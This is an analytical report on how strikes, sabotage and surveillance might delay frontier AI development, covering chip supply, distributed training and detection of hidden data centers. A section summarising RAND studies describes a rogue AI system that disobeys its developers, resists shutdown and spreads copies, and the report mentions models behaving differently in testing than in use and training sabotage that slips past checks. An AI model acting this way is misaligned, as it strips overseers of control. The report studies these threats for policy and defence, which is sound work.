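Iran could replace broken centrifuges from its own workshops, but AI developers cannot make their own chips. Most depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, including those designed by Nvidia. Other plants package each processor with stacks of fast memory. The simulation's author counts at most about ten advanced chip and packaging plants in the world, and estimates that destroying them would remove over 90 percent of new compute for years.

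That makes these factories the nearest equivalent to a scarce supply of centrifuges. They meet two of the conditions that helped Israel at al-Kibar, because they are a bottleneck and the target could not easily rebuild them alone. A chip factory takes years to build and equip. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. There is also no large stock of idle chips to fill the gap. CNAS (2026) reported that American companies were already unable to buy enough chips in May 2026.

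Memory is another possible bottleneck. A processor is useless without it, and only a few companies make the kind that AI chips need. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that share doesn't show how hard it would be to replace. An attacker might hit the memory plants instead of TSMC, so protecting only TSMC would leave a project exposed.

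A strike on chip factories affects only chips that have not yet been made, so it achieves less the closer a project is to its goal. If total compute grows 2.5 times a year, 84 percent of the compute that will exist in two years has yet to be added. The share is 60 percent for a project one year from its goal and about 20 percent for one three months away, and in the latter case many of the chips will already have left the factory. The developer could make up the shortage by taking chips from other users.

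A strike on TSMC's factories works best two years or more ahead, before the AI systems that might justify it have been built. Kreps and Fuhrmann found the same pattern in attacks on nuclear facilities, but a government considering such an attack could at least point to a reactor with no other plausible use, whereas TSMC's factories also make chips for phones, cars and hospitals. Evidence of danger would probably come from powerful models, and by then most of the necessary chips would be installed.

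An attacker that waited for better evidence would have less time to act, as well as less to gain from hitting the factories. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how two countries could restrain AI development, finds that growth in compute shortens the time one side has left to respond after catching the other breaking the rules.

A country that attacked chip factories could also cut off its own supply. A Chinese attack on TSMC would hurt American developers most, but it would also cut off the Nvidia chips that China smuggles in. If the United States attacked TSMC, it would destroy its own main supplier. These losses would matter less to a government that wanted to stop AI development everywhere, as Yudkowsky does, than to one that wanted to stay ahead.

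### Better algorithms shorten the delay

Algorithms become more efficient while the destroyed chips are missing, so a developer needs fewer replacements to reach its goal. The rate of improvement is hard to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The study does not cover the past three years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can see his company's own research and guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year.

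The next table applies these rates to two severe attacks, assuming physical compute would otherwise grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. In the first, the attacker keeps physical compute at a tenth of what it would have been without the attack. In the second, the existing chips survive but no new ones arrive, and the project needs ten times today's effective compute to reach its goal.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay if compute stays at a tenth of its old path | Delay if no new chips arrive |
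|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years | The project never reaches the goal |
| 1.8 times | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

The estimated delay from the second attack varies almost fivefold depending on which published rate is right. An attacker who cannot narrow that range does not know whether destroying the world's chip factories would delay a project by half a year or by more than two years.

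These delays are probably underestimates, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If the shortage halved the pace of that research, the 1.1 years in the middle row would become 3.3. The simulation includes this link between compute and software progress. It also assumes that an improved algorithm helps equally in small and large training runs. If some improvements help only in very large runs, a country without large clusters would not benefit from them, and the delay would be even longer.

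### Whether investors would keep paying

The simulation's weakest assumption is that the country is determined to build on schedule. Its author states this condition and concedes that bombing would frighten investors and insurers. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by five big cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow or draw down their savings, so lenders' confidence matters more than it used to.

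The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a year late would cost the owners of an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over the center's life. If losses scale with capacity, the owners of a 1,000 MW campus would lose more than $5 billion, not counting any damage.

If a strike destroyed 90 percent of compute and investors then halved their orders, a project due in two years would finish about ten months late, assuming supply otherwise grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The strike alone would delay the project by less than two months, and the halved orders alone would delay it by about eight. Most of the delay would therefore come from investors cutting their orders, and a credible threat of a strike might be enough to make them do so.

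The evidence from the Gulf is mixed. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, warned that trillions of dollars of AI investment were exposed to such attacks, but most of the large projects under construction there went ahead. Investors in the Gulf could also treat the danger as regional. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which AI work belongs in which countries. Companies worried about Iranian drones can build more in the United States, but they would have fewer alternatives after an attack on the American mainland.

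A government could pay for replacement hardware instead. Epoch put AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of American GDP and roughly the size of the US defense budget. A country at war might well spend that much, though it would have other uses for the money.

### Whether the state would keep racing

The lag formula and the simulation both leave out politics and estimate only how long destroying its hardware would delay a government that wants to continue. Iraq increased its effort after Osirak and Syria apparently gave up after al-Kibar, so the nuclear record does not settle how a government would react. A great power that believed a rival had bombed it to stop it from getting superintelligence would have strong reasons to continue, but it might also accept a deal, especially if its own project had alarmed it.

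A country whose AI hardware was destroyed would probably retaliate. If the United States answered a Chinese strike by destroying 90 percent of China's compute, both countries would make slower progress, but the gap between them would be about the same. China would then have fought a war without catching up, though an attacker that wanted time for safety research might still count the strike as a success.

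### When AI systems do the research

The simulation also assumes that AI research speeds itself up, which is why its author thinks no campaign against compute alone could hold a determined state back indefinitely. Use of AI for research is rising. Epoch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. But spending measures use of the agents, and the research could be advancing far more slowly.

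The capacity to run AI agents may also recover faster from a strike than the number of chips does. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times, partly because newer hardware is better at running agents. If that rate continued, a country that lost 90 percent of this capacity but still added new capacity as planned would, a year later, be less than two months behind where it would otherwise have been.

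Iran's engineers survived the loss of their centrifuges and could build more. A developer that had handed most of its research to AI systems would lose much of its research capacity along with the chips those systems run on, and its human staff might have stopped doing that work themselves. The more the developer relied on AI to speed up its AI research, the more a strike would slow that research at first.

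Hendrycks and Khoja argue that in such a race, a lead of months becomes equal to years of ordinary progress. If they are right, a short delay could also matter more, but the attacker would gain that lead only if its own data centers survived the retaliation.

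## Software that can be copied, moved and corrupted

Bombs can destroy a developer's chips but not the files it has copied elsewhere. These may include the weights of its finished models, the code that trained them and the records of past experiments. Most of the staff would probably survive too, and many of their methods are in published papers. The value of what survives depends on whether the developer wants to use a model it already has or build a better one.

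### One model in numbers

DeepSeek v3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024 for anyone to download, has 671 billion weights. Stronger open models have appeared since, but DeepSeek v3's size makes it a convenient example. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models may have taken more. The figures below are rough calculations that assume Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, running at 40 percent of their peak speed during training.

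| Task | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Store DeepSeek v3's weights at one byte each | 671 gigabytes |
| Store everything needed to resume its training | About 9 terabytes |
| Send the weights over a home connection (60 megabits a second) | About 25 hours |
| Send them over a fast link between data centers (10 gigabits a second) | About 9 minutes |
| Run one copy | 16 chips, in two servers |
| Train a successor with as much compute as Grok 4, in 100 days | About 145,000 chips |

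If a strike destroyed 99.9 percent of those 145,000 chips, the remaining 145 could run nine copies of DeepSeek v3, each serving many users at once. Training the successor on them would take more than 270 years. Destroying chips can therefore delay the next model, but it does very little against a model that already exists.

Enriched uranium that survives a strike is less useful than model weights that survive one, because a state that has hidden enough uranium for one bomb can build only that bomb, while a developer with one set of weights can run as many copies as it has chips for.

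Keeping many copies also gives thieves more chances to steal one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments better protect weights and training methods. A developer that responded by keeping its weights at a single guarded site could lose them in one strike. Encrypted backups avoid most of this conflict between preventing theft and surviving a strike, because the developer can spread the copies widely and guard only the keys.

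### Training one model at several sites

Surviving chips are more useful if they can work together from different places, but ordinary training requires them to exchange results after every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about eight days over home internet connections, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

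In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets each site work alone for much longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and gets its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends off the difference.
4. The system averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model. Every site loads the update and starts the next round.

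Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and two sites lower it to 0.46 and 0.42. The drops of 0.04 and 0.08 average 0.06, so the shared value becomes 0.44. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which considerably improves the finished model.

Exchanging results once every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would then cut the ten years to a little over one. These estimates include only communication time and assume that the shortcuts do not harm the model.

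Splitting training across sites does harm it somewhat, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests a factor of six, but nobody has tried training across that many.

DiLoCo is still worthwhile on slow connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights over links of 100 to 200 megabits a second. The chips did useful work 36 to 53 percent of the time with DiLoCo, compared with only 1 percent with ordinary training. However, the DiLoCo model was slightly worse at predicting words after training on the same amount of text.

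Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), can also keep training when chips fail. Groups of chips send in their updates without waiting for one another, and the central computers carry on with whichever updates arrive. A group that has failed can later copy the current state from another group and rejoin. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88 percent of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can shrink when chips fail and grow again when they recover.

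Those were random faults that engineers could repair, whereas a missile strike might permanently destroy a whole site and the network around it. But the design shows that the other sites can keep running if one is lost.

### The largest runs so far

The biggest public tests of training over the internet come from small companies that pool other people's chips. The table compares the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

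| Model | Parameters | Sites | Operations | Time spent computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 | 82% | 32.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | No figure | 3 × 10^23 | No figure | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | 5 × 10^23 | 94.5% | 67.1% |

The scores come from *Covenant-72B*, by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who built the last of the three models. The numbers of operations for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on each model's number of parameters and amount of training text.

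Each participant in the Covenant run supplied at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. They sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to keep the exchange short, and saved most of the rest for later rounds. At least 70 participants took part, joining and leaving as they liked.

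The result was about as good as Llama 2, a model of similar size that Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models were trained on different data. It still suggests that distributing the training did not greatly reduce quality at this scale, but Llama 2 was three years old by then.

Covenant-72B used roughly a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in training runs over the internet had been growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, which Epoch AI doubted. Covenant-72B is slight evidence for that doubt, since it used less than twice the compute of Consilience.

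The main obstacle is collecting enough chips. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers for medical research, is the largest project of its kind. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of what training Grok 4 took. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that much money would buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run, but Bitcoin pays its participants.

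A government whose main training site had burned down could link other data centers instead of depending on volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from large companies that link their own data centers, and notes that several frontier models had already been trained across linked data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt training run might work across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. In a smaller test of Google's new method, a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched one trained in a single data center, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

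Suppose a developer loses a 1,000-megawatt campus and has eight 100-megawatt sites left. If the factor of 1.5 holds at that size, the eight sites together are equivalent to a single site of about 530 megawatts. Without distributed training, the developer would have to use just one of the 100-megawatt sites. Distributed training therefore makes the total compute that survives a strike more important than the size of the largest surviving site, and an attacker would have to destroy many more buildings to cause the same delay.

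### Corrupting a training run

An attacker could also corrupt software or data without damaging the buildings that house it. No state is publicly known to have done this to a frontier AI developer. The nearest case is Stuxnet, the code that broke centrifuges at Natanz.

Like the people who built Stuxnet, a saboteur of AI would need detailed knowledge of the target, including the developer's private code and how its engineers check their work. Testing the attack would be harder than testing Stuxnet on a cascade of centrifuges, because a frontier training run occupies a huge number of chips for months, and a flaw that ruins a small model may do nothing to a large one. Anyone with the access needed for sabotage could also copy the weights or read the research, and sabotage would risk losing that access. A country that is behind might gain more from stealing a rival's model than from delaying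 it.

Sabotage in a training run can look like ordinary faults, as it did at Natanz, but developers constantly measure the run's progress. Late in the Covenant run, the model's error stopped falling, so the engineers reduced a setting that helps control how far each update moves the model, and this helped. Engineers might deal with minor sabotage the same way.

The Covenant run was open to strangers, so its software also had to screen out bad contributions. It tested whether a participant's update reduced the model's error on sample text, and it limited the influence of unusually large updates. Checks like these catch damage that makes a model measurably worse, but they are less likely to catch a change that affects only its behavior in rare situations. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing than in use, which would make such a change even harder to find.

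Once engineers notice the damage, they can usually go back to a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. They then lose mainly the time the chips spent on bad training. If sabotage begins on day 40 of a 100-day run and the engineers discover it on day 45, they lose five days plus whatever time the investigation takes. If they discover it only after the run ends, they lose 60 days and may also have to discard other models trained on the corrupted model's output. They also need to know which checkpoint is clean. Google's system keeps a log that lets engineers replay a run exactly, which should make it easier to find when the trouble started.

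Secret sabotage is therefore most damaging when it stays hidden for a long time, as Stuxnet did. It would probably be hard to repeat, because a developer that discovers the sabotage can search its other systems for the same weakness and warn other companies. Training software also changes often, so an attacker's knowledge of it would go out of date sooner than knowledge of the IR-1 centrifuge, which Iran used for many years. An attacker would need a series of different methods to keep delaying a project. A suspicious developer's extra checks might delay it more than the sabotage itself, but nobody has measured this.

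### When the target is a running AI system

Strikes and sabotage are normally meant to stop people from building something. Some researchers also worry about an AI system that is already running, no longer obeys its developers and resists attempts to shut it down. RAND published three studies of this problem in 2025.

Somani and colleagues studied how prepared governments and companies were for a loss of control over AI. They found no agreement on which abilities make one likely, or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

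*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It leaves out missile strikes on data centers and power plants because they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

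Vermeer considered setting off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. He thought a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions, and that nobody could know in advance how well it would work. Large computing facilities may be better shielded than much of what people depend on. The pulse could cripple the power grid, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. He concluded that this may not be a viable option.

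Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful, since hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. It has many alternative routes for data and belongs to thousands of organizations in different countries, so Vermeer doubted that one government could turn it off. A capable AI system might also find other ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

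The remaining measure was to fight the AI system with other software. One kind of program would spread and use up the computing capacity the rogue system needed, and another would find and delete the rogue system's copies. Vermeer considered this more promising than the other measures, partly because the defenders could run their programs on whole data centers. But no such tools existed, and they might get out of control themselves. Restrictions that kept them under control could also make them too weak to defeat the rogue system.

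Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable, which made prevention especially important, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. His pessimism applies to a system that has already spread. If officials can still locate the system, he thinks cutting power to a data center or a region would probably be better than any of the global measures. This may not require force, since the building's owner can usually switch off the power.

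The third study, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), reports on four exercises held in 2025 with 50 participants, about two-thirds of them analysts and the rest current or former officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and have spread worldwide. The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, but if an AI system was responsible they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, and it would be hard to pursue both responses at once.

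The players also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines and no ready way to counterattack. They asked for secure communications, backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing. The exercise gives some evidence of what officials would lack in this scenario, but not of how likely the scenario is, because its designers assumed that the AI agents could spread.

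### Why weapons programs are little help as a precedent

Reactors and centrifuges depend on people to copy them, hide them and repair the damage from an attack, and governments can threaten, bribe, sanction or negotiate with people. Sanctions and threats helped keep inspectors in Iraq after 1991. It is unclear what a government could offer an AI system or threaten it with. The players in RAND's exercises could not communicate with the AI agents, and they wanted to understand such a system's motives better to help them do so.

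Partial success is also worth less. Destroying 90 percent of a country's centrifuges can slow its nuclear program. But suppose an AI system has copies in 1,000 places and the defenders have a 99 percent chance of removing each one. They should expect about ten to survive, and the chance of removing them all is about 1 in 23,000. The survivors could then start spreading again.

Hardware limits where a copy can run and how well it performs. Each copy of a model as large as DeepSeek v3 needs a couple of expensive servers, so it could not simply run on home computers and phones. A surviving copy with few chips would also be slower and less capable than a system with whole data centers. Destroying or disconnecting chips might therefore weaken such a system even if it did not eliminate it. How much that would help depends on how well the system could obtain more chips, and past strikes on reactors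 and enrichment plants provide no evidence about that.

Stuxnet's spread, which its developers could not stop, is a closer parallel to the AI case than the damage it did at Natanz. But Stuxnet could not change its own code in response to defenders, so once security companies identified it, they could detect and remove it with ordinary tools.

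## Finding hidden AI projects, and the risk of creating them

An attacker has to know both where an AI project is and what it is building. A government could train a dangerous model in a secret data center, or in a known one that outsiders believe is serving customers.

### What satellites and power lines reveal

Large data centers are easy to spot if nobody tries to hide them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a computer program that tells data centers from other buildings in satellite pictures. The program recognised every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones.

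Smaller sites escape notice mainly because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations that assume the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed. The limit of 10^24 operations comes from MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100 chips | Power | Typical cooling | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Many cooling towers or very large chillers | 7 hours | 5 months |
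| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks | 40 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | The kind of unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings | 9.5 months | 400 years |

A site with 1,000 chips could therefore break MIRI's limit within a month while looking like a hospital from above, but it could not train a model near the frontier. As algorithms improve, the same site could train more capable models. If efficiency kept rising 2.8-fold a year, then after about four and a half years, a five-month run on those 1,000 chips could match Grok 4's training run.

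The 10 MW threshold comes from a single public analysis and assumes that nobody is hiding anything. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that hiding a site at sea would be difficult, because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance, and that an ordinary-looking industrial building would probably be easier. Public searches also depend on recognizing familiar designs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts found Amazon buildings in Mississippi because the buildings looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

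Heat shows whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center. The cooling units were already on the roof, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the computers were not yet running.

Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have those too. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. A state could also keep a site off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough power for 100,000 H100s.

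Analysts can find a data center and estimate its computing power without knowing who uses it or what its chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a campus in Nebraska has 237 MW of computing power, equivalent to 199,000 H100s. It names Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave analysts "in the dark about who uses it".

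### Counting chips

Because few companies make AI chips, sales of the chips are better recorded than their use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had identified data centers holding only 15 percent of the total. Many of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner probably belong to known smaller companies. They expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A million H100s in one place could match Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, but the missing chips are more likely to be scattered among many owners.

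Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations cover almost 300,000, and Epoch considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent. If all the allegations were true, the total would be 3 million at the lowest rate and about 375,000 at the highest. Epoch's final estimate also allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

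*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls do not themselves reveal where a chip goes after its sale. Investigators usually find out late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest on 1 October 2026 of a Californian businessman accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards, by which time a training run could have finished.

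Smuggled chips are also a poor sign of a secret project, because ordinary companies want them. A $120 million order in Epoch's evidence was for a maker of electrical appliances.

### Staff, informants and intercepted messages

Unlike buildings and sales records, people can reveal what a project is for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and looking for unusual hiring or chip rentals. But it expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because the research needs relatively few chips and leaves little other physical trace. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

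Scher and Thiergart consider spies, whistleblowers and interviews highly feasible and think they would take less than a year to prepare. But an informant may know only one part of the work or may be lying, as Curveball was about Iraq's mobile laboratories. Intercepted messages are harder to fake and can show what managers intend. A lack of them could mean either that no project exists or that its team is careful. Several companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence, so overhearing them say it in private would add little.

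The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation, which suggests that the agencies still have work to do in this area.

### How much one sign is worth

Suppose analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret AI project. They then spot a sign, such as a guarded building with its own power plant, that appears in 80 percent of countries with a secret project and 15 percent of countries without one. Out of 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a project and 900 would not. The sign would appear in 80 of the 100 and 135 of the 900, so only 80 of the 215 countries with the sign, or 37 percent, would have a project.

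The table extends the example to other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Real cases that fit, out of 100 | Innocent cases that fit, out of 900 | Probability of a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| Two independent signs, equally reliable | 64 | 20 | 76% |
| Two signs, the second merely repeating the first half the time | 72 | 78 | 48% |
| Two reports from the same source | 80 | 135 | 37% |
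| The sign is absent | 20 | 765 | 2.5% |

These error rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for secret AI projects. The satellite program's score measures only how well it finds data centers, most of which have nothing to do with secret AI projects.

Two signs are independent if the innocent explanation for one does not make the other more likely. Heat and a large power line are not independent, because every large data center has both. Signs can also depend on a shared source, which is harder to notice. For example, the many reports based on Curveball's statements amounted to little more than one piece of evidence.

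Estimates of chip smuggling have a milder form of this problem. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure as a starting point for a later estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers. The three estimates are fairly close, partly because the other two drew on CNAS's work. Epoch also estimated smuggling in two ways, from chips that left legal channels and from chips on sale in China, and warned that some chips may be in both sets of evidence.

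The last row of the table holds only if real projects usually show the sign. If a state hides its work so well that the sign appears in only 20 percent of real projects, not seeing it lowers the probability only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent. This is why the lack of evidence from Iraq before 1991 should not have reassured anyone. But good concealment also makes the sign less informative when it does appear, because seeing it raises the probability only to 13 percent. In 2002 analysts attributed the missing evidence to Iraqi concealment but still gave great weight to the aluminum tubes.

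Webster applies the same reasoning to AI in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, which suggests that a huge guarded complex may hide an AI data center. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert program would conceal such evidence. That is true, but it gives no reason to suspect this complex more than any other guarded site.

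Choosing a building to attack is harder than judging whether a project exists. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counts more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. About a tenth of the organizations involved had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or bodies under American sanctions, so such ties are a weak sign. If exactly one of 250 sites housed a secret project, a sign with the error rates above would also flag about 37 sites that did not. Each flagged site would have a 2 percent chance of housing the project. A site flagged by two independent signs would have a 10 percent chance, and one flagged by three would have about a 38 percent chance.

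### Whether attacks would drive AI work into secrecy

Iraq's secret weapons program after the Osirak raid is the usual warning that an attack can push the program it was meant to stop into secrecy. Nobody is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI project to stop it, so the evidence on how developers would react is indirect.

The fear that a government would take over its AI companies after an attack is based mostly on analogy with Iraq. Governments are already becoming more involved in AI without being attacked. In *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, recommended long-term contracts for leading AI companies and national priority for their supplies, with the goal of American leadership in AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses the physical security, staff vetting and counterintelligence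 of a national project. According to the journalist Williams in The Spectator, Beijing blocked the sale of the AI start-up Manus to an American buyer. If state control increased after an attack, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase the attack had caused.

There is better evidence that attacks lead builders to bury or scatter their sites. The United Arab Emirates began considering both after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers. But these measures can protect sites without keeping them secret, and the Emirati plans were soon in the news. We can still only infer from Iraq and Iran that a country would go on to hide such sites.

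Sanctions provide the closest evidence that outside pressure makes AI developers publish less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Chinese announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, and that this probably made China more secretive. In 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. But the share of Chinese computing power captured in the study's database stayed between 10 and 20 percent, so outsiders lost less information than China's withdrawal from the Top500 would suggest. An air strike might increase secrecy much more, or it might make secrecy seem pointless because the attacker had found the site anyway.

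There are no international AI inspectors to expel yet, but an attack could keep them from ever being admitted, as the bombing of Iran helped to keep IAEA inspectors out of the damaged sites. Shutting them out would make it harder to verify rules on AI in data centers, which Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could do within a few years with a serious effort. Satellites and sales records can point to a suspicious building, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, says people must then go in and check for chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would also have inspectors look for hidden rooms inside declared data centers.

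Even with inspections, some chips would probably stay hidden. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to control AI together and locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The other 1.5 percent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, roughly twice the number needed to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. A forecast quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* gives China an 80 percent chance of being able to divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. The AI Futures Project says it is still very uncertain about covert projects. An attacker with no agreement and no inspectors would know considerably less about where chips were hidden.

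Several things make secrecy difficult, and the best documented for China is its dependence on foreign chips. IFP projected that Chinese production of AI chips would reach only 1 to 4 percent of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. A secret project that needed new chips would have to import them or take them from other Chinese users, and either could attract attention. The smuggling figures show that large numbers of chips still get through. The physical need for power and cooling also makes secrecy harder, though less so for small projects.

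Commercial projects are also harder to hide because developers need customers and investors, and their permits and public statements can reveal a site. A government could avoid this by funding a secret project alongside the public companies. International staff might leave or disclose the work if their employer became a military project, but that is a guess, and a government could hire only its own citizens.

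These obstacles mostly limit the size of a hidden project, and they would remain after an attack. The largest projects would probably stay visible behind better defenses, while governments would have more reason to start smaller ones in secret. The threat of an attack could have some of the same effect and make the signs less reliable. If developers hid well enough that the sign appeared in 40 percent of real cases instead of 80, seeing it would raise the probability of a project to 23 percent instead of 37. If innocent companies also began guarding and burying their data centers, and the sign appeared in 30 percent of innocent cases, that probability would fall to 13 percent.
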